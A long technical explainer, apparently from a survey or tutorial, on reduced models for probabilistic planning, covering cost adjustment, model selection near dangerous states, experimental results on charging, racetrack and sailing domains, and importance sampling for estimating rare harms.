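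A small one-step error can ruin a plan if the agent visits the state many times. In air travel, a step that succeeds one time in 25 and costs 1 has to be tried 25 times on average, so success lowers the remaining cost by 25. Leaving out success gives a one-step error of only 1/25 × (−25) = −1, but the agent then stays where it is and tries forever, so the number of visits and the total error are both infinite. A selector that ranks outcomes by one-step error alone would discard the only outcome that leads to the goal, so it also needs to check that the goal stays reachable, as Pineda and Zilberstein's greedy method does.

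Computing V_out and V_kept requires solving the full model, which the planner is meant to avoid. Values from a simpler model can be misleading. For example, in the determinization where nothing goes wrong, the edge has a value of 1, so the slip on FAST gets a score of 0.1 instead of 10.1.

Recomputing the scores after each change would solve this for the robot. The street's value is correct even in the determinization, because recovery has only one outcome. The fall on RETURN therefore scores 100, and the selector restores it. The edge's value then rises to 101, the slip on FAST scores 10.1, and the selector restores that as well. The resulting model has detail on FAST and RETURN, and the planner chooses SLOW. This procedure is only an illustration, and it requires values for the edge and the street, which a heuristic search on the determinization would never visit.

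### Putting the missing cost into the price

A planner can also leave the outcomes out and charge for them. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this cost adjustment. They replace the cost of each action in the reduced model with

C′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σₛ′ T′(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over the outcomes the reduced model keeps. The new price is the true expected total minus whatever the reduced model will add later on its own. It equals the original cost plus the one-step error.

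If the robot's model keeps only safe arrivals, the sum is zero for both speeds. The costs are then 11.1 for FAST, 5.02 for SLOW and 101 for RETURN, so the planner chooses SLOW. The model is still a determinization with no slips or falls, so a fast planner for deterministic problems can solve it.

Saisubramanian and colleagues state that the adjusted model leads to optimal choices as long as it preserves a way to the goal. By definition, an action's adjusted cost plus the average true value V of its kept outcomes equals Q(s, a). The smallest Q(s, a) over the actions in s is V(s), so the true values satisfy the reduced model's Bellman equation.

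The method improves the agent's choices without giving it a plan for the outcomes the model omits. When the robot slips while executing SLOW, it reaches an edge that the plan didn't cover and has to replan. The new plan is good because the action costs are right, but the robot has to wait for it. A 0/1 model that represents SLOW in detail already has an action planned for that edge.

#### When the price turns negative

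If the model keeps the slip on FAST and drops the safe arrival, FAST always leads to the edge, whose value is 101. The true total cost of FAST is 11.1, so its adjusted cost is 11.1 − 101 = −89.9, which rewards the robot for going fast. The adjusted cost is negative whenever the states reached by the kept outcomes have an average value higher than the action's true total cost. Cost adjustment therefore suits models that drop bad outcomes better than it suits pessimistic models, such as the determinization that worked best in triangle-tireworld.

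Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that negative adjusted costs can create a cycle with a negative total, which an agent could repeat forever to keep lowering its cost. A determinized model can't contain such a cycle if its adjusted costs are computed from exact values. Each step costs Q(s, a) − V(s′), and a cycle enters and leaves each of its states once, so the total is the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the cycle. No term in this sum is negative, because V(s) is the smallest Q(s, a). Individual adjusted costs can still be negative, and standard planners may rely on nonnegative costs.

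A cycle can have a total of exactly zero, which can cause trouble. If the model keeps only the failure of the air travel step, that step leads back to the same state. When it is the best action there, its adjusted price is V(s) − V(s) = 0, so the agent can repeat it without adding to the total. A planner that starts from an estimate of zero for this state never raises it, even if a more expensive route to the goal remains. Earlier decisions may then steer the agent towards the state because its estimate is still zero. The optimality result therefore needs positive adjusted prices as well as a reachable goal.

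### Learning the prices from features

The exact prices require Q and V for the full model, and a planner that has those no longer needs a reduced model. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore learn approximate prices. They take features of a state that strongly affect what actions cost there, and estimate C′(s, a) = g(f(s), a), where f(s) is the list of feature values and g is a learned function. Learning takes four steps:

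1. Generate small sample problems from the same domain.
2. Solve them exactly.
3. Compute the adjusted price of every action in every state of the samples.
4. Fit g to these prices, and use it to set the prices in the large problem.

Learned action costs can differ between states, unlike the labels that Pineda and Zilberstein carry over from small instances. If the features include what lies next to the sidewalk, FAST can have a cost of 11.1 beside a street and 1.12 beside a lawn, so one determinization gives the robot the right speed in both places.

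If g lacks the feature that distinguishes the lawn from the street, it can at best learn an average cost for each speed, and safe states can again outweigh rare dangerous ones. When half of the sample states are beside a street, FAST averages 6.11 and SLOW 4.02, so the robot goes slowly everywhere. When only a tenth are, FAST averages 2.12 and SLOW 3.22, so the robot goes fast everywhere, at an expected cost of 12.22 on the mixed route. The switch happens when about 24% of the sample states are beside a street.

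Using estimated prices also removes the guarantee against negative cycles, because the terms no longer cancel exactly. If the kept outcomes make some true prices negative or zero, a small error in g could create a negative cycle.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on the sailing domain, where a boat crosses a grid while the wind changes direction at random. They solved deterministic models with the A\* search algorithm and the others with LAO\*, and let the agent replan when necessary. They averaged the results over 100 trials and counted replanning in the planning time. A 0/1 model with learned costs gave almost optimal results on most problems and kept the speed of a reduced model. They say that several other domains gave similar results but don't name them.

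The evidence is promising but thin. The paper is a three-page abstract with results for one domain, and its main result combines two changes, the 0/1 model and the learned action costs. Learned costs may also work better in sailing than in the street example. In sailing, an action's cost depends largely on the wind and the boat's heading, which the state already records, while the robot's costs on the street depend on a rare accident two steps away.

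### Switching between models in robotics

Roboticists developed a similar idea in motion planning, where a model describes how the robot moves and how much space it takes up. Styler and Simmons (2017), in *Plan-Time Multi-Model Switching for Motion Planning*, simulated a mobile robot pulling a trailer through a hospital. Their algorithm keeps several models of different fidelity and, while it plans, tries to pick the one that best handles the immediate surroundings, so a single plan has more detail in some places than in others. Switching made planning more efficient than using one model throughout, without making execution less reliable.

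Their models differ in how accurately they represent motion, while the principles in a portfolio differ in which outcomes they keep. Switching during planning can also save a model selector work, because Φ is defined for every state and action but a heuristic search needs its output only for the states it examines. In a large building, the planner might never have to choose a level of detail for a distant corridor.

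*Using Multiple Fidelity Models in Motion Planning* (Styler, 2018) accounts for uncertainty by padding the robot, which means planning as if it were larger than it is. The planner chooses the amount of padding according to whether it can find a robust plan. Padding keeps the robot away from obstacles without estimating how harmful a collision would be, so the planner needs no probabilities or values. But the planner can't use padding to weigh a small risk against a long detour, as it could with an adjusted penalty.

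For both kinds of switching, the accuracy of a model's predictions is a poor guide to where detail is needed. A simple model may be wrong about exactly where the robot stops in an open hall without affecting the plan, but an equally large error beside a street could reverse the choice of speed. The one-step error accounts for this difference because it multiplies the chance of a wrong prediction by the severity of its consequences.

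Other people's behavior is also uncertain, and a planner can model it at different levels of detail. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a simple model in which a person carries on as before. A more complex model predicts that the person will act optimally without regard to the robot, and a still more complex one includes how the robot influences the person. The more complex models can improve the robot's plan but take more computing time. A robot alone in a wide hall could use the simple model, while a robot meeting someone in a doorway may need to predict how the person will react to it.

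The choice is harder when the robot has to infer its state from sensors, because the planner must reason about every state the robot might be in. *Efficient planning under uncertainty with incremental refinement* (Saborio and Hertzberg, 2019) estimates how relevant each element of a planning problem is. These estimates can direct effort to the parts that matter, but they carry the same danger as an inaccurate value for the edge of the sidewalk. If an estimate misses an element that becomes important two steps later, the planner may never examine that element closely enough to correct the mistake.

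In *Adaptive Modeling for Risk-Aware Decision Making* (2019), Saisubramanian proposes adjusting a model's level of detail so that it accounts fully for a known set of risks and stays simple elsewhere. She and Zilberstein presented *Adaptive Outcome Selection for Planning With Reduced Models* at a robotics conference the same year. If a person can identify the dangerous states in advance, a selector can add detail wherever the agent is likely to reach one of them, without using the full model's values.

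## Using more detail near dangerous states

A selector that adds detail near dangerous states needs information about which states are dangerous and how likely the agent is to reach them. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein have a person identify the dangerous states and estimate the chance of reaching them by sampling. Their planner uses the full model where that chance is high and only the most likely outcome everywhere else. This gives a 0/1 reduced model.

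### States that are unsafe for replanning

The method addresses the danger of stopping to plan in a place such as a street or an intersection. A person identifies the states that are unsafe for replanning by naming features they share, such as "in the street". The function D(s′) is true for every state s′ with such features.

The states where a reduced model M′ could leave the agent unprepared form the set

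NSE(M′) = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0, D(s′) is true, and s′ is not in θ′(s, a) }

where θ′(s, a) is the set of outcomes that the reduced model keeps for action a in state s. A state belongs to the set if the action can really lead there, a person has marked it, and the reduced model leaves that outcome out.

NSE stands for "negative side effect", a term Saisubramanian and Zilberstein take from a 2016 paper on AI safety by Amodei and colleagues. In that paper, it means damage an agent does because its objective covers only some aspects of its environment. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use it for damage that results from planning with a reduced model.

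Solving the full model removes the problem but also the time savings. A well-chosen determinization may avoid the problem, but finding one is hard. Penalizing the agent for replanning in a marked state has no effect on the plan if the reduced model has no outcome that leads there. The penalty could still help rank finished reduced models by simulating each one, but that requires a search through all of them.

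### Why the detail belongs in earlier states

For the robot that can slip to the edge of the sidewalk and then fall into the street, using the full model in the street itself changes nothing, because the only action there is recovery, which has a single outcome. The robot gets into the street by falling during RETURN, an action it takes at the edge. If the model leaves out that fall, the plan never reaches the street. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore add detail in the states that lead to the marked dangerous states.

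How far before a dangerous state the detail must start depends on its purpose. Suppose the street is the only marked state and the model has full detail only at the edge. The robot still goes FAST. If it slips, its plan has no action for the edge, but the edge isn't marked as unsafe, so it can replan there. The new plan includes both outcomes of RETURN, so the robot has a recovery action ready if it falls. Full detail one step before the street therefore keeps the robot from arriving there without a recovery action, but doesn't stop it from going FAST.

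Using full detail only at the start is worse, because the robot again goes FAST and its plan covers the edge but not the street. In the eight 0/1 models, the robot chooses SLOW only when there is detail in both places.

### The selector

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein choose where to add detail as follows:

1. A person names the features of states that are unsafe for replanning.
2. The program generates small sample problems by random walks of limited length through the target problem. Small instances from the same domain can serve instead.
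3. LAO\* solves each sample.
4. The program uses the samples and the features to estimate each state's reachability, the chance that the agent gets from there to a marked state.
5. Wherever this chance reaches a threshold for at least one marked state, the reduced model keeps all outcomes of the actions. Everywhere else, it keeps only the most likely outcome.
6. The planner solves the resulting model, and the agent replans if it still reaches a state without an action.

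The experiments use thirty samples and a threshold of 0.25. The method only requires solving small problems and, unlike the one-step error, doesn't need the values V of the full model.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein don't give the length of the random walks used to estimate reachability or explain how an estimate carries over to states outside the samples, although the features presumably play a part. They also don't say whether the estimated chance of reaching a state is based on the random actions of the walk or the actions in the plan that LAO\* finds. They note that the estimates converge to the true values with more samples and longer walks, but the true chance of reaching the street depends on whether the robot goes fast or slowly.

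### The three test domains

The first domain is an electric car that can buy electricity from the grid and sell it back while parked. The car charges or discharges at one of three speeds, or stays idle. Each state records the battery level, the time, the demand for electricity, its price distribution and any announced departure time. The most important uncertainty is when the owner will leave. The owner announces a departure with probability 0.2 between four and six hours after parking, and with probability 0.05 at other times.

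The charging records cover four months of 2017 on an American university campus. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein grouped them by battery level at arrival and departure and selected 25 representative cases. Drivers at such a station unplug once the car is charged, so the researchers changed the parking times to up to eight hours, as if the cars were parked at work. They used the battery capacity and charging speeds of a Nissan Leaf and tested four reward functions.

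In this domain, the danger is that the car can no longer reach the charge its owner requires by departure. The features for marking states are the time until departure, whether it is a peak hour, and whether the battery has enough charge to sell. Missing the required charge is bad for the owner, but the car is parked and has half an hour between decisions, so it can replan safely. The domain therefore tests whether the agent has an action ready rather than whether replanning is dangerous.

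The second domain is the racetrack, in six versions. The car slips with probability 0.1, and its acceleration is off by one unit with probability 0.2, so errors are twice as likely as in Pineda and Zilberstein's large experiment. The features indicate whether the next state is a wall, a pothole or the goal, and whether the car is moving away from the goal.

The third domain is sailing. Its six instances combine three grid sizes with a goal in the opposite corner or in the middle. The features are the angle between the boat's direction and the wind, and whether the boat is moving away from the goal.

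The experiments compare the 0/1 model with one that keeps the most likely outcome of each action and with an M(2, 0) reduction that greedily selects two outcomes. A\* solves the deterministic models and LAO\* the rest. All results are averages over 100 simulated runs.

### Side effects, cost and planning time

The first measure is the average number of times the agent arrived in a marked state without an action to carry out.

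| Instance | 0/1 model | Two outcomes | Most likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging, reward 1 | 0 | 7.16 | 12.91 |
| Charging, reward 2 | 0 | 6.60 | 11.88 |
| Charging, reward 3 | 0 | 8.24 | 19.42 |
| Charging, reward 4 | 0 | 12.09 | 19.90 |
| Racetrack-Square-3 | 0.20 | 0 | 20.80 |
| Racetrack-Square-4 | 7.20 | 10.73 | 21.90 |
| Racetrack-Square-5 | 9.03 | 16.30 | 21.20 |
| Racetrack-Ring-3 | 0 | 0 | 23.40 |
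| Racetrack-Ring-5 | 17.00 | 11.58 | 26.20 |
| Racetrack-Ring-6 | 3.28 | 3.33 | 28.00 |
| Sailing-20, corner | 0 | 30.26 | 51.40 |
| Sailing-40, corner | 9.88 | 15.98 | 13.51 |
| Sailing-80, corner | 13.25 | 16.70 | 50.30 |
| Sailing-20, middle | 0.12 | 14.82 | 50.09 |
| Sailing-40, middle | 1.11 | 33.15 | 9.59 |
| Sailing-80, middle | 0 | 11.61 | 52.90 |

The 0/1 model had fewer side effects than the most-likely-outcome model on every instance, and none in charging. The charging figures are probably totals over the 25 cases, because an eight-hour stay has at most 16 half-hour steps and so can't include 19.90 arrivals. If so, even the most-likely-outcome model left the car unprepared less than once per stay on average.

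The 0/1 model and the two-outcome model had mixed results on the racetrack. The 0/1 model averaged fewer side effects over the six tracks (6.1 against 7.0), but the two-outcome model did better on Square-3 (0 against 0.20) and clearly better on Ring-5 (11.58 against 17.00). The two were almost equal on Ring-6. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein conclude that the 0/1 model had the fewest side effects overall in all three domains, but they give no confidence intervals, and the small gap on the racetrack could be chance. The average of 0.20 on Square-3 means 20 side effects in 100 runs, which could have come from twenty different runs or from one very bad one.

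More detail doesn't always reduce side effects. On both sailing problems with a grid size of 40, the two-outcome model led to more side effects than the most-likely-outcome model, and to more than three times as many when the goal was in the middle. Keeping a second outcome can change the boat's route, and the new route may pass more marked states that the model doesn't cover.

The researchers also measured how far each model's cost exceeded the optimal cost, and how much planning time it saved compared with solving the full model. These are averages of their figures over the instances in each domain:

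| Domain | Extra cost: most likely | Extra cost: two outcomes | Extra cost: 0/1 | Time saved: most likely | Time saved: two outcomes | Time saved: 0/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | 34% | 35% | 8% | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Racetrack | 33% | 17% | 7% | 99% | 80% | 97% |
| Sailing | 68% | 34% | 4% | 91% | 67% | 86% |

The 0/1 model had a lower cost than the most-likely-outcome model on all 16 instances and a lower cost than the uniform two-outcome model on 15. The exception was Ring-6, where its cost was 8.30% above optimal, compared with 6.41% for the two-outcome model. It also saved more planning time than the two-outcome model on 12 instances, including Square-5, where it saved 94% and the two-outcome model saved 34%. This is the strongest result in the paper, because the 0/1 model gets closer to the optimal cost than the two-outcome model and usually takes less time.

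A model with a lower cost can have more side effects. On Square-3, the two-outcome model had no side effects, but its cost was 22% above optimal. The 0/1 model had a few side effects and a cost 0.26% above optimal. On Ring-5, the 0/1 model also had the lower cost and more side effects.

Two unclear details make the results harder to check. The side-effects table lists a track called Ring-3 where the cost table lists Ring-4, and it is unclear whether they are the same track. The planning times include replanning, but the paper doesn't say whether they include generating and solving the thirty samples.

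The choice of competitors also favors the 0/1 model, because both of the others plan for no exceptions. The experiment doesn't include a model with one primary outcome and k = 1, which had already done well in Pineda and Zilberstein's racetrack experiments. That model has an action for every state that a single exception can lead to from its planned route, so it might have removed many of the side effects without a person having to mark states.

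### A threshold of 0.25 and a danger of 0.1

In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's example, the probability of a slide is 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. Both are below the 0.25 minimum for their selector to add detail. Whether the selector would detect the danger on the three-block trip depends on how it computes reachability. The table gives the chance of at least one slide during the rest of the trip.

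| Assumed behavior | From the first block | From the second | From the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Speed chosen at random | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Always slow, the optimal plan | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Under the second and third assumptions, the selector uses determinization everywhere and the robot drives fast all the way, at an expected cost of 9 instead of 7.2. Under the assumption that the robot always drives fast, the selector adds detail on the first block only. The robot drives slowly on that block and fast on the other two, at an expected cost of 8.4. The three blocks are equally dangerous, but the first has the highest reachability because more of the trip lies ahead. A selector that looks only one step ahead would find a chance of at most 0.1 and add no detail anywhere.

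The robot that has to slip twice is a harder case. From the edge, the chance of falling into the street is 0.1. From the start, it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if the robot goes FAST, and 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 if it goes SLOW. All are below 0.25, so the selector keeps determinization in every state and the robot goes FAST. The paper doesn't include this calculation, but the result holds however the missing details are filled in, as long as the chances reflect the true probabilities.

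The threshold of 0.25 is only the value used in the experiments. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein say that users can vary it and that doing so changes both the sensitivity to side effects and the computing time, but they report no results for other values.

A much lower threshold solves the robot's problem. At 0.05, the selector adds detail at the edge but not at the start, so the robot has the recovery action ready after a fall but still goes FAST. To make the robot go SLOW, the threshold must be at most 0.01 if the selector assumes that the robot goes FAST, and at most 0.002 if it assumes the optimal plan. At that point, the reduced model includes every outcome of every uncertain action, so it is the same as the full model.

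The robot's problem has only four states, so solving it in full takes little computation. In a larger problem, a lower threshold can require much more. In the building with 15 steps through a hall and 5 through a corridor, detail in the corridor alone produced 32 possible sequences of outcomes. If a lower threshold adds detail on five steps of the hall, the number rises to 1,024, and with detail on all 20 steps it exceeds a million. A low threshold also requires precise estimates, which thirty samples may not provide.

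A more basic weakness is that the threshold compares probabilities without considering how bad the marked state is. The robot is as likely to fall beside a lawn as beside a street, so if a person marks both, every threshold treats them alike. The person could leave the lawn unmarked, but many dangers are worse than falling on a lawn and less serious than falling into a street.

Multiplying the chance of reaching the marked state by its cost would separate the street from the lawn. Beside the street, where recovery has a cost of 1,000, the product is 100 at the edge and between 2 and 10 at the start, depending on the speed. Beside the lawn, where recovery has a cost of 2, it is 0.2 at the edge and at most 0.02 at the start. A cutoff of 1 would therefore add detail only beside the street. This measure is close to the one-step error, but it uses costs supplied by a person instead of the values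 of the full model. Assigning a cost to each danger is harder than marking it.

### What the count of side effects leaves out

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's measure counts unprepared arrivals and gives every marked state the same weight, so a pothole, a missed charging target and a busy street count equally. They do, though, list severity among the properties of side effects and say that replanning may be a mild or a significant problem depending on the state.

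The count also misses dangerous choices when the agent has an action ready. With detail only at the edge, the robot goes FAST and falls into the street on one trip in 100. With detail at the start as well, it goes SLOW and falls on one trip in 500. The count is zero in both cases because the robot has the recovery action ready when it lands in the street. The two models are therefore equally safe by this measure, even though the robot falls five times as often with the first.

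The cost comparison can detect this difference if the model assigns the street a realistic cost and the simulations include enough falls. The low costs of the 0/1 model are therefore evidence that it chooses well in the test domains, but they are weaker evidence about rare dangers, since errors on these racetracks are common.

The count also leaves out how long each stop lasts. A deterministic planner may find a new route in a few milliseconds, while a planner that solves a detailed model may need several seconds. Each unprepared arrival counts as one side effect with either planner, but the robot spends far longer in traffic with the slower one. A fast planner with many unprepared arrivals could therefore expose the robot to less danger than a slow planner with a few.

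### Marking and learning the dangerous states

The method depends on a person knowing which states to mark as unsafe. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein state the principle that an agent should replan only in states the user has approved as safe, but their selector treats every state the user has not marked as safe. The robot could therefore stop to replan in a place that nobody had considered, which the principle would rule out. Applying the principle literally would mean marking every state as unsafe at the start, and the selector would then add detail in most of the problem until a person had approved enough states.

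In 2019, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein planned to automate part of the marking. They proposed generating sample problems and learning the risks from them with regression or decision stumps, which are classifiers that test a single feature. They also proposed using a few human demonstrations to learn which features and states are risky for replanning, and training a classifier to separate harmful side effects from harmless ones.

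In later work, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein study the broader problem of agents that cause harm because their designers did not describe it to them. The agent learns a penalty for side effects during use, from human feedback or its own exploration. It ranks its objectives by importance, and a slack limits how much of the main objective it may give up to reduce side effects. They found that the approach reduced side effects, but that different kinds of feedback biased what the agent identified as a side effect in different ways.

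This later work changes the meaning of "side effect", which had meant reaching a state for which the agent has no plan. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, define side effects as undesirable effects of an agent's actions on the environment that its model leaves out. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) uses a still broader definition, based on changes in the real world, good or bad, and points out that an inaccurate model may fail to predict them. Under either definition, the robot's fall could count as a side effect even if the robot had an action ready in the street.

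The broader problem also makes it harder to say how much safety is worth. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that an agent may be unable to reach its goal without any side effects, and that the acceptable trade-off depends on the user. Task performance and side effects are hard to compare when they are measured in different units, such as minutes of travel and damage to a lawn. Planning with reduced models has the same difficulty, since someone has to decide how much extra planning time to accept for a safer arrival.

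*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) examines in more detail how a robot can learn about harm from people. The robot starts out assuming that all its actions are harmless and has a limited budget for questions. It groups states with similar features into clusters, asks about some states in each, and asks more often about clusters where earlier answers showed its beliefs to be wrong. It also chooses whether to request, for example, approval of an action, a correction, or a choice between two actions, taking into account the effort for the person and the chance of getting an answer.

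A classifier then uses the answers to predict whether each action in each state causes no harm, mild harm or severe harm, which carry penalties of 0, 5 and 10 in the experiments. Some kinds of feedback reveal only that an action is unacceptable, and the robot then treats the harm as severe. In a simulated city where walking on grass is mildly harmful and walking on grass with puddles is severely harmful, such feedback leads the robot to treat both as severely harmful.

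This way of asking has an advantage over random walks when dangers are rare, because the robot takes at least one state from every cluster in each round, however unlikely it is to reach that state during its work. It could ask about the street without ever falling into it. But the clusters depend on the available features, so if these don't distinguish a lawn from a street, the robot may ask about the lawn and apply the answer to the street.

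Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated domains, including a robot that should avoid breaking vases and the Atari game Freeway. It caused about as much harm as the competing methods, or less. In the city domain, a robot that knew nothing about side effects reached its goal at an average cost of 36.1, compared with 51.4 for a robot with perfect knowledge of the harms and 49.2 for one that learned from feedback. The extra cost came from avoiding harm, so the learning robot behaved much more like the one with perfect knowledge.

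A learned penalty of this size would not protect the robot from a rare fall. Suppose the only cost of the street is a severe penalty of 10. RETURN then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, FAST costs 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2, and SLOW costs 3 + 0.02 × 2 = 3.04, so the robot goes FAST. It would go SLOW only if the penalty were above 240. Anand and Saisubramanian allow different weights on the task and on side effects, but a weight large enough to make the robot go SLOW here would also apply to every other severe harm.

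Labels for harmful actions don't show which states are unsafe for replanning either. Breaking a vase is harmful, but the robot can safely stop next to the pieces and plan. Stopping to plan in an intersection is harmful, even though driving through it is not. To learn which states to mark as unsafe for the 2019 selector, a robot would have to ask people whether it may stop in a given state. It could keep the same clustering and the same method for choosing questions.

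The answers might be less reliable than in the 2024 experiments, which used simulated users and a set of existing game recordings. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that feedback, when given, is immediate and accurate, and they plan to check these assumptions in studies with real users.

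## Testing a reduced model for rare harmful outcomes

People who can name the harmful outcomes in a domain can also use that list to check a finished reduced model, whichever method produced it. The check has four steps:

1. List the harmful outcomes and give each a severity.
2. Find out which of them the reduced model leaves out, and how many exceptions it takes to reach each one.
3. Work out how often each harm happens when the agent follows its plans, and replans, in the full model.
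4. Report the probability of each harm separately from the average cost.

### The robot beside the street

The list has three entries for the robot that can slip to the edge of the sidewalk and then fall into the street. A slip to the edge is minor because it adds one extra move. A fall has a cost of 1,000. Landing in the street with no action ready is a separate harm. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein classify side effects by whether they are reversible, significant, avoidable and fully observable, which would make useful columns in the list. The list should also record how often the agent will do the job, because a 1% chance of a fall per trip becomes an 87% chance of at least one fall over 200 trips.

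The second step treats every outcome of every action as a link from one state to another, with length zero for primary outcomes and length one for exceptions. The length of the shortest path from the start to a harmful state is the smallest k for which an M(l, k) model contains that harm. The edge is at length 1 and the street at length 2, so a model with k = 1 includes the slip and leaves out the fall. The search ignores probabilities, so it takes far less computation than solving the full model. The k it finds is a minimum, because harmless exceptions along the way use up the same counter. In a 0/1 model, which has no counter, every omitted outcome gets length one, and the plan leaves out any harm at a length above zero.

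The third step can reuse the Markov chain that Pineda and Zilberstein built to compute the exact cost of acting and replanning. Let x stand for a state together with its exception counter, and let H(x) be the probability that the agent ever reaches the harm from there. H is 1 in the harmful state and 0 at the goal, and everywhere else

H(x) = Σₓ′ Pr(x′ | x) · H(x′)

From the edge, H is 0.1. From the start, it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if the robot goes FAST and 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 if it goes SLOW. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) also writes the probability of a rare event as the expected total reward of a policy.

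| Model and replanning | Speed | Expected cost | Chance of a fall | Chance of a fall with no action ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0, stop to replan after an exception | FAST | 11.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| k = 1, replan during RETURN | FAST | 11.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| k = 2 | SLOW | 5.02 | 0.002 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same expected cost, although in one of them the robot has no plan when it lands in the street. The zero for k = 1 depends on planning finishing before RETURN does. The tester should also compute the chance of a fall under the best policy for the full model, which here is 0.002. If the reduced model's figure is much higher, the problem is the choice of outcomes. If the two figures agree and are both too high, adding outcomes won't help, because even the best policy for this objective carries that risk.

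### How many runs a simulation needs

The exact calculation needs a plan for every state and counter value, so it suits small problems. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) similarly notes that dynamic programming can evaluate a policy when there are few enough states and actions, but larger problems require sampling.

If a harm has probability p on each run, n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the robot's two speeds this gives:

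| Runs | All miss the fall at high speed (p = 0.01) | All miss the fall at low speed (p = 0.002) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 299 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 1,497 | less than 0.000001 | 0.05 |

A tester therefore needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred fall even once.

By the same formula, a tester who sees no harm in n runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities of harm above roughly 3/n. The better determinization for triangle-tireworld succeeded on 50 of 50 attempts on nine instances, and each of those scores is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's 0/1 model had no side effects in 100 runs on each of three problems, one racetrack and two sailing. A model that caused side effects on 2% of runs could have produced the same result on any one of them.

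Measuring how often a harm occurs takes many more runs than seeing it once. According to *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015), if a harm has probability p, the relative error of an estimate from n plain simulation runs is about 1/√(n · p), so n has to be much larger than 1/p. The tester needs about 10,000 runs to estimate the 0.01 chance with a standard error of a tenth of its value.

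Average cost is just as hard to estimate. At high speed, 99 trips in 100 cost 1 or 2 and the other costs 1,002, so the standard deviation of a single trip's cost is about 100, nine times the mean. It takes about 1,300 simulated trips at each speed before the difference between the two mean costs, 11.1 and 5.02, is twice its standard error.

This matters for any learner that ranks reduced models by simulation. LEARNING-DET, the brute-force method, ranks models by chance of success and breaks ties by average cost. Suppose the street were a dead end, so that FAST succeeded on 99% of trips and SLOW on 99.8%. With 50 simulated trips per model, there would be a 61% chance that FAST succeeded on all 50. SLOW could then at best tie with it, and FAST would win the tie because its average cost is lower.

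The arithmetic applies less directly to the thirty samples in Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's selector, because each sample is a small problem built from several random walks rather than a single run. A walk that picks its speed at random and follows the true probabilities enters the street with probability 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006. The paper doesn't give the number of walks per sample. With three, all 90 walks would miss the street with probability 0.58, and with ten, all 300 would miss it with probability 0.16.

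### Importance sampling

With importance sampling, a tester can learn far more from each run by making failures common in the simulator and correcting for this afterwards. The tester draws runs from an altered distribution q instead of the true distribution p, then multiplies each result by the weight p/q, the ratio of the run's true probability to its probability under q.

For the robot's FAST choice, the test can raise the chance of a slip and the chance of a fall from 0.1 to 0.5 each. A run then ends in a fall into the street with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The real probability of such a run is 0.01, so its weight is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. The estimate is the number of falls times 0.04, divided by the number of runs. If 8 of 30 runs end in a fall, the estimate is 0.0107, close to the true 0.01. The estimate is right on average because 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01.

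The probability that the fall occurs in none of the 30 runs is 0.75³⁰, or about one in 5,600, compared with 0.74 for plain simulation. The standard error of the estimate after 30 runs is about 0.003, which plain simulation would need 990 runs to match.

The test changes only the simulator's outcome probabilities. The planner must keep using its own reduced model and probabilities, because otherwise the test would measure a different agent.

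The altered distribution must also give some chance to every run that matters, or the estimate will be wrong however many runs the tester makes. Raising failure chances everywhere makes estimates of average cost unreliable on long trips. An ordinary step with true probability 0.9 and simulated probability 0.5 has weight 1.8, so a run of 20 ordinary steps has a weight of about 127,000. Such a run comes up about once in a million simulated runs, and the estimate depends heavily on whether it appears. The tester should raise the chances only near the hazards.

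Importance splitting keeps the probabilities unchanged and divides the route to the harm into stages. *ARES* (2016) describes the method, which multiplies the estimated chances of getting from each stage to the next. For the robot, the tester makes 30 runs from the start to estimate the chance of a slip, and another 30 from the edge to estimate the chance of a fall. The probability that at least one set of runs doesn't produce its event is 0.08, whereas 60 plain runs miss the fall with probability 0.55. But the method requires restarting the simulator from the edge, which not every simulator allows.

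### Sampling rare harms while planning

A planner can use the same correction to choose its actions. In *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020) modify DESPOT, a planner for agents that can't observe their state directly. Before each action, DESPOT draws a limited number of possible futures, called scenarios, and looks for the plan that does best across them. This is also a reduced model, because it leaves out every future that isn't drawn. If DESPOT draws scenarios at their natural frequency, it tends to miss the rare harmful ones. The modified version, IS-DESPOT, draws important scenarios more often and reweights them to match their true probabilities.

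The clearest test of IS-DESPOT is a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The tiger is behind the right-hand door with probability 0.01, and opening that door then carries a penalty of 10,000. Opening a door without the tiger gives a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and gives the correct answer 85% of the time. IS-DESPOT draws the rare state 60% of the time. It came close to the optimal policy with 32 scenarios, while plain DESPOT fell short even with 500.

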